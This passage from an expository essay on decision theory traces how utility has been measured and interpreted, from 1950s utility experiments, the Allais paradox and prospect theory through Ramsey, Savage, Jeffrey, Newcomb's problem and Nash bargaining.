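Each column is the same step in utility above the last. Student 9 needed 10 to 12 cents to go from 1 to 3 but at least 25 cents to go from 3 to 5, so extra cents were worth less to him as his winnings grew. Student 1 needed 10 cents to go from −1 to 1 but only 5 or 6 cents to go from 1 to 3.

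Fifteen of the nineteen students passed the checks. Of the other four, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The experimenters retested eight students a few days to several weeks later. The new range for an amount overlapped an earlier one in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six failures came from a foreign student who had some difficulty with the language.

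This evidence is better than the Harvard predictions but covers less. The students chose between simple bets for less than a dollar, nearly all with even chances. The results were less clear with other odds or prizes. Davidson and colleagues asked seven students to bet on one side of a four-sided die, and two of them seemed to give the side different probabilities depending on the prizes. Four of the other five treated it as less likely than one in four. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, set out to measure the utility of things other than money. Moscati reports that in an experiment they ran in 1955, with seven music students and classical records as prizes, so many choices were intransitive that even an ordinal utility function was hard to find.

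In 1961 Suppes himself described the experimental work on utility as "entirely too fragile" to support the claims sometimes made for the theory. Most economists were not worried. In *Measuring Utility*, a history of the subject, Moscati (2019) calls the years from 1950 to 1965 the "age of confidence".

### Two choices that no utility function fits

Maurice Allais, a French economist, led the opposition to expected utility theory at a conference in Paris in 1952. His best-known argument does not depend on measuring utilities. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a version with modest prizes. Someone will draw a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball. You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

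| Option | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B and C. With A or B they will probably get nothing, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of a larger prize. With C they can be certain of £1,000, and they don't want to risk it.

No utility numbers fit both preferences. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers B to A, then

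0.19·u(1,200) + 0.81·u(0) > 0.20·u(1,000) + 0.80·u(0).

Subtracting 0.80·u(0) from both sides gives

0.19·u(1,200) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.20·u(1,000).

If she prefers C to D, then

u(1,000) > 0.80·u(1,000) + 0.19·u(1,200) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.80·u(1,000) from both sides gives

0.20·u(1,000) > 0.19·u(1,200) + 0.01·u(0).

This is the reverse of the first result. We assumed nothing about the shape of the utility function, not even that more money is better, so a more flexible curve would not remove the contradiction. The preferences violate the independence axiom. A and B give the same result if the ball is red, and so do C and D. The two problems differ only in that shared result, and under the axiom this difference should not affect the choice.

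Some theorists answer that we have described the outcomes badly. A person who chooses D and draws the blue ball gets nothing after having a 99 per cent chance of at least £1,000, and her frustration is part of the outcome. With B she expected to get nothing anyway. Suppose £0 has a utility of 0, £1,000 a utility of 1 and £1,200 a utility of 1.1. Then B has an expected utility of 0.209 and A has 0.20. D has 1.009 before we count the frustration, and C has 1, so C comes out higher only if the frustration lowers the utility of drawing the blue ball by more than 0.9, or nine-tenths of the value of £1,000.

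A person who feels like this is consistent. *Why MEU?* compares her to a mother in economist Mark Machina's example, who has one treat and two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preference, because the average of two numbers can't be higher than both. But the mother cares about fairness, and her preference makes sense once we include that in the outcomes.

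Redescription is a good defence of these people's rationality, but the theory loses some of its predictions. Each new feature adds a new utility number. If our only evidence for the size of the frustration is that she chose C, we have not predicted her choice. We need to estimate the number from other evidence, such as her choices in other problems where she might feel the same way.

In *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) reported that people's preferences between lotteries had violated most of the other axioms in experiments too.

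### Prospect theory

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which changes expected utility theory in two ways. It assumes that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that they give probabilities weights that differ from the probabilities.

Suppose we give Ann 1,000 euros and then offer her either 500 more for certain or an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. We give Carl 2,000 euros, and he must either lose 500 for certain or take an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both are choosing between 1,500 euros in total for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In Bernoulli's theory, they should make the same choice if they start with the same wealth and have the same utility function for total wealth. In prospect theory, Ann may take the sure gain while Carl gambles to avoid the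 sure loss, even if they have the same utility function for gains and losses, because their reference points differ.

For a gamble that gives a gain of x with probability p and otherwise a smaller gain of y, the value is

w(p)·U(x) + (1 − w(p))·U(y),

where w(p) is the weight of the probability p. Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p. The weights in this formula add up to 1, so U is still unique up to positive affine transformations. (When a gamble mixes gains and losses the weights may not add up to 1, and the theory fixes the utility of no change at 0.)

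The weights can explain the Allais choices without any mention of frustration. In the 1992 version of the theory, the best prize in a gamble gets the weight of its own probability. The next prize gets the extra weight that comes from adding its probability. Suppose that w(0.19) = 0.25, w(0.20) = 0.26 and w(0.99) = 0.91, and keep the utilities of 0, 1 and 1.1. Then

- A is worth 0.26 and B is worth 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.275.
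- C is worth 1 and D is worth 0.25 × 1.1 + (0.91 − 0.25) × 1 = 0.935.

So the person chooses B and C, because raising a chance from 19 to 20 per cent adds 0.01 to its weight, while raising it from 99 per cent to certainty adds 0.09.

Weights also affect what we can learn from gambles about someone's utility. Studies of w have found that, on average, people give a probability of one-third about its true weight but treat two-thirds as about 0.51. For a man with these weights whose utility is exactly proportional to money, a two-thirds chance of 100 euros is as good as 51 euros for certain. An experimenter who assumes expected utility will conclude that 51 euros has a utility of 0.67, on a scale where 100 euros has a utility of 1. A two-thirds chance of 51 euros is as good to him as 26 euros for certain, so the experimenter gives 26 euros a utility of ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.44. The experimenter therefore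 fits a strongly bent utility curve to a man whose true curve is straight.

If the experimenter uses a one-third chance of 100 euros instead, the man says it is as good as 33 euros, so 33 euros gets a utility of 0.33. But 26 euros already has a utility of 0.44, which contradicts the man's preference for more money. Real measurements show conflicts of this kind. *Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007) compared five methods of measuring utility from risky choices and found clear violations of expected utility.

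### Gambles compared with judgments of strength

Since the 1970s, researchers had compared utilities measured from gambles with people's judgments about which improvement is larger, and had often found that the two differed. The differences seemed to confirm that VNM utility is not strength of preference, but they might have come from the weights people give to probabilities. The researchers had assumed expected utility, and different ways of using gambles gave utilities that differed from each other about as much as they differed from the judgments.

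In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) tested this with students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, near Paris. They interviewed 50 students individually and dropped three who had not understood the instructions. The choices were hypothetical because the sums were large, starting at 5,000 francs (about 830 dollars).

The first method finds equal steps in utility whatever a student's weights are. It asks for the amount t that makes these two gambles equally good:

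- a one-third chance of t, otherwise 1,000 francs
- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000 francs

If w is the weight of one-third, indifference means that

w·[U(t) − U(5,000)] = (1 − w)·[U(2,000) − U(1,000)].

The experimenters then put t in place of 5,000 and asked for the next amount, and repeated this until they had six steps. The right-hand side stays the same, so each step adds the same utility, and nobody needs to know w.

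The other method used no gambles. The students named an amount above t such that going from t to that amount would be as strong an improvement as the first step, from 5,000 francs to t. They continued in the same way up to the sixth step. These are the average answers in francs.

| Utility | From gambles | From judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 1/3 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
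| 1/2 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 2/3 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but all five were in the same direction, and the last was more than 3,000 francs. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students gave too much importance to the first step because they compared every later one with it.

The experimenters also asked 34 of the students what sure amount was as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the top sum and 5,000 francs otherwise. The average answer was 13,329 francs. If we assume expected utility, this amount has a utility of 0.67. If the two-thirds chance is given a corrected weight of 0.51, the utility is 0.51. Interpolating from the table gives a utility of about 0.45 based on the earlier gambles and 0.42 based on the judgments. The gap between 0.67 and these other measures was highly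 significant, but the gap after the correction was not. Utilities from gambles with a one-third chance, which need no correction, agreed with the other measures.

The experimenters took the weight of 0.51 from earlier studies rather than fitting it to these answers, which makes the agreement more impressive. But they applied the same weight to everyone and compared only averages, because the results for individual students were too noisy to be significant. With 34 or 47 people, the tests could also have missed a real difference, although they did detect the error from assuming expected utility.

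The experiment would have turned out differently with people like Bea, who gets the same satisfaction from every euro but ranks gambles by the average square root of her satisfaction. If her first step went from 5,000 to 8,048 francs, she would put the end of the sixth step at about 23,300 francs in her judgments and about 34,100 in her gambles. The students' averages are closer together, and their gambles gave the lower figure. So the group did not behave like Bea, though some students may have.

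Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder that found similar agreement for health. Participants compared the percentages of time a person might suffer from migraine, and their judgments matched their risky choices once the analysis allowed for probability weights.

### Agreement and meaning

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the two methods measure the same thing. The volume of cold water in litres is almost exactly its weight in kilograms, but volume is not weight, and the numbers differ for oil. Similarly, utility from gambles may match strength of preference for French students thinking about money without being the same concept. We can still describe Bea without contradiction.

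The agreement may also arise because the students used the same rule of thumb for both tasks. Abdellaoui and colleagues themselves suggest that their gambles make people think about strength of preference. A student who compares t with 5,000 francs has to ask whether getting t instead of 5,000 makes up for getting 1,000 instead of 2,000 in the other case. The questions about sure amounts were meant to rule out this explanation, since their format makes a different rule of thumb more likely. They make it less plausible but don't rule it out.

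The match between the numbers also depends on a convention. As Baccelli and Mongin showed, we can represent a ranking of changes by ratios instead of differences, and the numbers for the judgments would then no longer match those for the gambles. But the students answered by naming sums of money, and whichever convention we use, the sums they judged to be equally strong improvements were close to those they treated as equal steps in their gambles.

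If people's judgments of strength of preference reliably match their utilities in gambles, an experimenter can ask them which improvements are larger and use the answers, with the right probability weights, to predict their choices under risk. Abdellaoui and colleagues recommend this particularly when people's choices are too inconsistent to reveal their utilities directly. They limit the proposal to judgments that researchers can firmly connect to observed choices, so an ordinalist could use the method without taking a view on what the judgments measure.

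## Utility as the agent's expectation given a decision, from 1954

A student deciding whether to study for an exam has to judge for herself how likely she is to pass, unlike a gambler who is told the odds by an experimenter. She can then ask how good she should expect things to be if she studies and if she doesn't. Her answers depend on what she believes and what she wants, so to infer them from her preferences, we have to work out her beliefs and her utilities together.

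### Ramsey's coin

The Harvard experimenters could not separate what a prize was worth to a player from how likely he thought he was to win it. Frank Ramsey had already found a way to do this in 1926, which the philosopher Richard Bradley summarises in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004). Ramsey first looks for a proposition that the agent thinks is as likely to be true as false, and whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. He uses it to measure her utilities, and then uses those to measure how strongly she holds her other beliefs.

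Suppose Ann prefers tea to milk and does not care how a coin lands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, she gives heads a probability of 0.5 if she is indifferent between "tea if heads, milk if tails" and "milk if heads, tea if tails". If she thought one side more likely, she would prefer the offer that gives her tea on that side. The die with nonsense syllables in the Stanford experiment served the same purpose as the coin.

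Give tea a utility of 1 and milk 0. If juice is as good to Ann as "tea if heads, milk if tails", it has a utility of 0.5. If coffee is as good as "tea if heads, juice if tails", it has a utility of 0.75. Now offer her tea if it rains tomorrow and milk if it doesn't. If she finds this exactly as good as coffee, then

P(rain) × 1 + (1 − P(rain)) × 0 = 0.75,

so she thinks rain has a 75 per cent chance. Nobody had to tell her any probabilities.

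The last step assumes that Ann doesn't care about the rain itself. If she had a picnic planned, tea on a rainy day might be worth less to her than tea on a dry one, and the calculation would confuse her dislike of rain with her doubt that it will rain. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and proposes a version that doesn't need propositions the agent is neutral about in this way.

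### Savage's bets

Leonard Savage proved a complete theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished outcomes, which the agent cares about, from states of the world, which she is unsure about and can't control. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For instance, walking without an umbrella leads to a miserable walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't.

Savage defined belief by preferences between bets. Ann considers rain more likely than snow if she would rather win a prize in case of rain than the same prize in case of snow. To turn such comparisons into a number, we can toss a coin four times. Suppose Ann is equally happy to bet on any of the 16 possible sequences of heads and tails. If she prefers betting on rain to betting that one of 10 listed sequences will come up, but prefers betting on a list of 11 to betting on rain, her probability for rain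 is between 10/16 and 11/16. Four more tosses would make the range 16 times narrower. Savage's axioms ensure that such comparisons are consistent and can be made as fine as we like, so they determine a single probability function. He could then use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to find utilities for the outcomes, up to positive affine transformations.

The axioms include completeness, transitivity, and a "sure-thing principle" that has the same role as independence. Another axiom requires that Ann's preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the size of the prize. Savage also assumes that an outcome is equally desirable in every state. Without this assumption, bets do not reveal beliefs, as the case of a football fan shows.

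Suppose Carl would pay more for a ticket that pays 10 euros if his team wins than for one that pays 10 euros if it loses. He may think his team has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and give 10 euros a utility of 2.5 whatever the result. The tickets are then worth 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to him. But he may think his team has a 50 per cent chance, and enjoy spending money more when he is celebrating. If 10 euros has a utility of 3 after a win and 2 after a defeat, the tickets are again worth 1.5 and 1. If the utility of every other sum varies with the result in the same proportion, he will make the same bets in both cases. Savage's method yields a probability of 60 per cent in both, because it assumes that the result doesn't affect the utility of money.

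One could describe the outcomes more fully, as "10 euros while celebrating a win" and "10 euros after a defeat". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so Carl would have to rank an act that gives him "10 euros while celebrating a win" if his team loses. Fuller descriptions make the axioms more plausible but more of the acts nonsensical, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an internal tension in Savage's theory.

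### Jeffrey's formula

Savage's theory also needs care when a decision affects how likely the states are. Here are the utilities of a student who wants to pass her exam but dislikes studying.

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 8 | −2 |
| She doesn't study | 10 | 0 |

Whether she passes or fails, her utility is 2 higher if she hasn't studied. If we treat passing and failing as Savage's states, it follows that she should not study. This is bad advice if she thinks studying would raise her chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9.

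Richard Jeffrey proposed a different formula in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The desirability of an act A is

Des(A) = Σ P(s | A)·Des(A & s),

where the sum runs over the states s, and P(s | A) is the probability of s given that she does A. For the student this gives

- studying: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7.0
- not studying: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.0

So she should study. Comparing the acts one state at a time gives the wrong answer because it compares passing with passing and failing with failing, when the main reason to study is to pass rather than fail.

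A follower of Savage can reach the same answer by defining the states differently. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the student would pass whether or not she studied, a 40 per cent chance that she would pass only if she studied, and a 10 per cent chance that she would fail either way. Her decision doesn't change which of these is true, and the acts again score 7.0 and 5.0. But to choose these states, we must already know which states she considers independent of her acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a fact about her beliefs, which the theory was supposed to derive from her preferences.

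Jeffrey needs no such states because he treats everything the agent can believe or want as a proposition. "I pass" and "I study" both have probabilities and desirabilities, and an act is just a proposition that she can make true. His formula applies to other propositions in the same way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of a picnic that may take place in one of several parks. Suppose you give a picnic in Alder Park a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.3, and one in Buckeye Park a desirability of 4 and a probability of 0.1. If you learn only that it will be in one of these two, Alder Park is three times as likely as Buckeye Park, so the news has a desirability of

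0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

If we used the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 as weights, we would get 3.4, which is less than either park is worth. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, a proposition isn't undesirable merely because it is unlikely, so we have to set its own probability aside when we evaluate it. Desirability also depends on belief. If you came to think Buckeye Park as likely as Alder Park, the same news would be worth only 7, even though you liked each park as much as before.

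The desirability of studying doesn't depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. We could split the student's passing into good and bad marks, or split each of those by the weather, and studying would still have a desirability of 7.0, as long as the desirabilities of the parts average out to that of the whole. Jeffrey's theory therefore has no sharp distinction between the utility of an outcome and the expected utility of an act. Even "I study and pass" leaves much open, so its desirability of 8 is itself an expectation.

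Johanna Thoma, in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* (2019), reports that Jeffrey thought of an act's desirability as its "news value", or how much the agent would appreciate the news that she performs it. If the student thinks she is as likely to study as not, she expects a desirability of 6 overall, so learning that she will study would be good news and learning that she won't would be bad news.

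Some philosophers find it odd that the student should have a probability for her own decision while she is still making it. Wolfgang Spohn criticised Jeffrey's theory for this in 1977. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts it as an advantage, since agents are part of the world they think about and can have beliefs about themselves. The disagreement makes little difference in the student's case, because the two acts score 7.0 and 5.0 whether she thinks she has a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of studying.

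### When a decision is only evidence

The probability of passing given that she studies can be high because studying helps her pass, or only because it is a sign that she is the sort of person who passes.

Suppose the student believes that a careful temperament makes people study and also makes them pass, but that studying makes no difference to the result. Her conditional probabilities can still be 0.9 and 0.5, so by Jeffrey's formula she should study. Causal decision theorists think this is a mistake, because studying is unpleasant and would only give her evidence of a temperament she already has or lacks.

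They replace P(s | A) with a measure of how likely the state would be if she did A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, for example, used the probability of the conditional "if I did A, s would be true". If the student considers studying and not studying equally likely, her overall probability of passing is 0.7. She thinks studying wouldn't change it, so the causal formula uses 0.7 for both acts:

- studying: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5.0
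- not studying: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0

The scores have changed places. In the original case, where studying does help, the causal formula uses 0.9 and 0.5 and agrees with Jeffrey's.

The best-known case of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take a closed box, or take the closed box together with a clear one that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Let utility be proportional to money, and suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever people choose. Jeffrey's formula gives

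- the closed box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

The closed box already contains the million or it doesn't, and the agent's choice can't change that. If q is the agent's probability that it contains the million, the causal formula gives 1,000,000·q for taking only the closed box and 1,000,000·q + 1,000 for taking both, so the agent should take both.

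People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so usually end up much richer. The other side can reply that the predictor has offered those people a better choice, and that even they would have got $1,000 more by taking both. Jeffrey came to favour taking both boxes, and added a condition that a decision should still look best once you have made it. If you settle on the closed box, you become nearly certain that it contains the million, and you then wish you were taking the $1,000 as well. If you settle on both, you expect the closed box to be empty and are glad to have the $1,000. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that even without this condition, Jeffrey's formula supports taking both boxes once we represent the problem correctly.

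Joyce (1999), in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, distinguishes an act's auspiciousness, which Jeffrey's formula measures, from its efficacy, which is how good the act is at bringing about what the agent wants. We need this distinction to say what someone who takes both boxes expects. She expects to have about $11,000, and she knows that she would expect about $990,000 if she were taking one. She accepts both numbers but denies that she should choose by them. For her, then, the numbers that predict her choice are different from the numbers that describe how good she expects things to be given her decision. Even if causal decision theorists are right about what predicts her choice, Jeffrey's desirability is the right measure of how good she expects things to be given her decision.

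### How much preferences reveal

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences between propositions have a representation of Jeffrey's kind if they meet certain conditions. They must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must satisfy a condition called averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, the news that one of them is true must not be better than the news of each, taken separately, or worse than the news of each. If Alder Park is your favourite, news of a picnic in Alder Park or Buckeye Park can't be better than news of one in Alder Park.

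Another condition, impartiality, provides a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally likely. Suppose p and q are equally good, and r is better and incompatible with both. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally likely. Otherwise, combining r with the less likely one would put more of the probability on r, making that combination better. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every such r. Jeffrey admitted that he adopted the condition because he needed it for the theorem.

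These conditions do not determine a single probability function or make desirability cardinal. Here are two descriptions of the student. In the first, the student considers studying and not studying equally likely.

| Proposition | Probability 1 | Desirability 1 | Probability 2 | Desirability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | 8 | 0.54 | 9.33 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | −2 | 0.01 | −14 |
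| Not study and pass | 0.25 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 |
| Not study and fail | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Study | 0.50 | 7 | 0.55 | 8.91 |
| Not study | 0.50 | 5 | 0.45 | 7.78 |

In the first description she thinks that studying raises her chance of passing from 50 to 90 per cent. In the second she thinks it raises her chance from about 78 to 98 per cent, but she minds failing after studying far more than she does in the first. Both descriptions give the same ranking of these six propositions, and of every other combination of the first four rows. They differ, however, in which propositions are more likely. Not studying (0.50) is more likely than studying and passing (0.45) in the first description, but less likely in the second (0.45 against 0.54).

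To get the second description, we multiply each probability by 0.1·Des + 0.4, where Des is the desirability in the first description. We then replace each desirability by

Des′ = 1.4·Des/(0.1·Des + 0.4).

When we multiply a new probability by the new desirability, the term 0.1·Des + 0.4 cancels and leaves 1.4 times the old product, so averages over several rows follow the same formula. For studying, the formula gives 9.8/1.1 = 8.91, which matches the table. Des′ rises whenever Des does, so the ranking stays the same.

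In general, preferences fix desirability only up to transformations of the form

Des′ = (a·Des + b)/(c·Des + d), with ad − bc > 0,

where c·Des + d must be positive for every proposition, and the probabilities change along with the desirabilities. Thoma calls these fractional linear transformations. If c is 0, they are the familiar positive affine ones. If it isn't, they can change the ratios between differences. In the first description, studying and passing is 80 per cent of the way from failing without study to passing without study, and in the second it is 93 per cent of the way. So desirability has less structure than a cardinal scale, although it has more than an ordinal one.

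The exception is when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any nonzero c would then make c·Des + d negative for some proposition, and a probability can't be negative. So c must be 0, which makes desirability cardinal and leaves only one probability function.

With Savage's method, we would tell the two descriptions apart by asking the student whether she would rather win a prize if she doesn't study or if she studies and passes. In Jeffrey's theory, she need not have preferences about such a bet. She ranks only propositions she considers possible, each with the outcomes she thinks it would have. When two propositions are equally good, her preferences do reveal how likely they are relative to each other. But when one is good news and the other is bad, we can raise the probability of one and adjust the desirabilities without changing her preferences.

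The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they traditionally want to infer everything from preferences. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right here, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what a person believes. To get a unique answer, he proposes adding the person's judgments about which propositions are more likely. The student can rule out one of our two descriptions by saying whether she is more likely not to study or to study and pass. Enough such judgments, if they meet some conditions of their own, leave only one probability function, and desirability becomes cardinal.

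Bradley adds preferences between conditionals instead, such as "if the coin lands heads, I study". In *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory*, he shows that a rational ranking of conditionals determines a unique probability function, and a desirability function up to the choice of scale. An observer could then infer a person's beliefs and desires from their choices alone, if those choices include conditional options. Conditionals let us attach a prize to an event of our choosing, which restores some of the power of Savage's method.

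### Do complete worlds need utilities?

The desirability of studying is an average over the ways things might go if the student studies. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argued in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that these averages need not ultimately come from utilities for complete worlds, in which nothing is left open.

Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a full physical description of the universe, an agent's utility function assigns each world a number, and a program could calculate that number as precisely as we like. The agent's expectations are then averages of these numbers. This is demanding for an agent that cares about people or beauty, because its utility function would have to identify them from a list of facts about particles.

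Requiring a program also rules out some simple preferences. Suppose your utility is 10 if you ever push a certain button and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of a world day by day can output 10 when it finds the push. But if you never push the button, the program can never output −10, because you might still push it the next day.

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can evaluate propositions directly. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be divided further, so there are no complete worlds to evaluate. For the button, you need only the probability that you will ever push it. Suppose you initially give "never" a probability of 1/2, "on day 1" 1/4, "on day 2" 1/8, and so on. Your expectation at the start is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. After one day without a push, the probability that you will ever push the button falls to 1/3, so you expect −3.3. After two days it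 falls to 1/5, and you expect −6. You can calculate each expectation, although no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. If you could push the button now, you would expect 10, so you should push it.

In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of agents, agreed that a utility function over microscopic physics is a bad model, because an agent would have to redefine what it cares about whenever it learned more physics. But she thought Jeffrey's framework gave at best a hint of a solution, since it doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how their desirabilities change with new observations. She also thought we could keep utility functions and define them in terms of the things the agent cares about, such as people.

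Kosoy also changed the button example so that someone picks a computer program at random and pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. You can calculate the probability of a push on or before any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can calculate as precisely as we like. So your expectation is no easier to calculate than the utilities of complete histories were.

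She also doubted that we need such utility functions. If each day of waiting brought a small benefit, pushing the button on any day would be worse than pushing it the next day, and never pushing it would be worst of all, so there would be no best plan. Demski answered that he did not want to rule out preferences that people might really have.

Kosoy's example shows that starting from propositions instead of worlds isn't enough to make an agent's expectations computable, but it doesn't show that the expectations have to come from utilities for complete worlds. The student can judge studying to be worth 7.0 without having an opinion about everything a complete world includes, such as how the universe ends.

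### A pattern of choices or a state of mind?

Jeffrey thought of desirabilities as degrees of desire, while Savage presented his utilities and probabilities as a convenient way to represent preferences. According to the abstract of his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of probability and instead treated it as a condition for consistently applying the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

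A related dispute is about what preference is. Economists who favour revealed preference treat preference as a pattern in people's choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), and Thoma has more recently defended a version of it for empirical economics. Daniel Hausman understands preference as a state of mind that helps explain choices, as do Franz Dietrich and Christian List.

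An agent with a false belief makes a good test. Suppose there are two jars in Ann's kitchen, one with tea and one with coffee. She takes the left jar because she thinks it contains the tea, but someone has swapped the contents. If p is her probability that the tea is on the left, her expected utility from the left jar exceeds that from the right by

(2p − 1)·(u(tea) − u(coffee)).

This is positive if she prefers tea and thinks the tea is on the left, or if she prefers coffee and thinks the coffee is on the left. Even if we knew how much she would pay to have the left jar instead of the right, we couldn't separate her belief from her taste. Suppose she would pay 80 cents, and her utility is proportional to money. She may be 90 per cent sure that the tea is on the left and value tea at 1 euro more than coffee, or she may be only 60 per cent sure and value it at 4 euros more.

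On the behavioural reading, Ann prefers the left jar to the right one. This is true, and it is enough to predict what she will do tomorrow if she learns nothing new. If we instead described her choice by what she got, we would conclude that she prefers coffee to tea and wrongly expect her to order coffee in a café.

A behaviourist can avoid the mistake by looking at more of Ann's choices, such as what she orders in cafés and whether she would rather win 10 euros if the left jar contains tea or if it contains coffee. These choices would show that she likes tea and thinks it is on the left, so her false belief doesn't refute the behavioural reading. But to summarise her choices well, the behaviourist now needs a probability as well as a utility. Even a full set of bets may fit more than one such pair, as Carl's bets on his team show.

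The mental reading better explains how Ann's choice changes when she learns about the swap. If her belief and her liking for tea are separate states that together cause her choice, the news should change only the belief, so we can predict that she will switch to the right jar. A behaviourist can make the same prediction from a pattern in how people's choices change with what they learn, but it is hard to see what explains that pattern if people don't have beliefs and desires. Ann's preference can't be the reason she takes the left jar if it is only the fact that she takes it.

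Someone who accepts the mental reading still has to find out which beliefs and desires Ann has. Thoma lists three assumptions behind any inference from choices. People's choices must mostly reflect their preferences, their preferences must mostly satisfy the axioms, and the probabilities and utilities in the theorem must be the person's actual beliefs and desires. The third is the hardest to defend, because a theorem shows only that we can represent her in a certain way, and there may be others. But the mental reading also lets us use evidence besides her choices. We can ask Ann what she thinks is in the jar, or notice that she read the label before the swap.

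Which reading we need depends on what we want to know. A shop can use patterns of choice to predict how many jars it will sell, at least while the labels are correct and customers' information doesn't change. But the student is still deciding whether to study, and she may not have a preference yet. If utilities only summarise her preferences, the advice to maximise expected utility can only mean that her preferences should be consistent. To work out the 7.0 and the 5.0, she has to consult her beliefs about the exam and how much she cares about passing it.

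An observer who wants to know how well an agent expects things to go needs the same information. If we see someone take both of Newcomb's boxes, we can infer that she prefers to take both, but we can't tell from her choice alone how much she expects to gain. She may expect to be $11,000 richer because she trusts the predictor, or over a million dollars richer because she thinks she has fooled it.

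## Utility, welfare and sums across people, from 1955

Even if we know exactly what two people want, we may not know which of them has more to gain. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone who can't use a concert ticket and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. Suppose the friends are Ann and Ben, and both have a VNM utility of 0 for going without the ticket. Ann's utility for getting it is 10, and Ben's is 6.

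If Ann gets the ticket, her utility is 10 and Ben's is 0. If Ben gets it, hers is 0 and his is 6. Total utility is therefore higher when Ann gets the ticket, by 10 to 6. But VNM utility has no natural unit, so we can double all of Ben's utilities. Total utility is then higher when Ben gets the ticket, by 12 to 10. His preferences are the same as before, and he will make the same choices between gambles. So the claim that giving Ann the ticket produces more total utility fails Suppes and Zinnes's test.

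The same thing can happen by accident. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, imagines two analysts who agree about two people's preferences for consumption and leisure and look for the policy with the highest total utility. One measures consumption in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars. Their formulas raise the first person's consumption to the power ⅔ and the second's to the power ⅓, so switching from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies the first person's utilities by 100 and the second's by only 10. The first person now counts ten times as much relative to the second, and the analysts recommend different policies.

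### Nash's product

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash published a theory of bargaining that avoids this problem. Suppose Ann and Ben can let chance decide who gets the ticket, and that nobody goes to the concert if they fail to agree. If Ann gets the ticket with probability p and Ben otherwise, their expected utilities are 10p and 6(1 − p). Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement:

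10p × 6(1 − p) = 60p(1 − p).

This is greatest when p is ½, so they should toss a coin. Doubling Ben's utilities gives 120p(1 − p), which is also greatest at ½. Adding a constant to his utilities makes no difference either, because it cancels when we calculate his gain.

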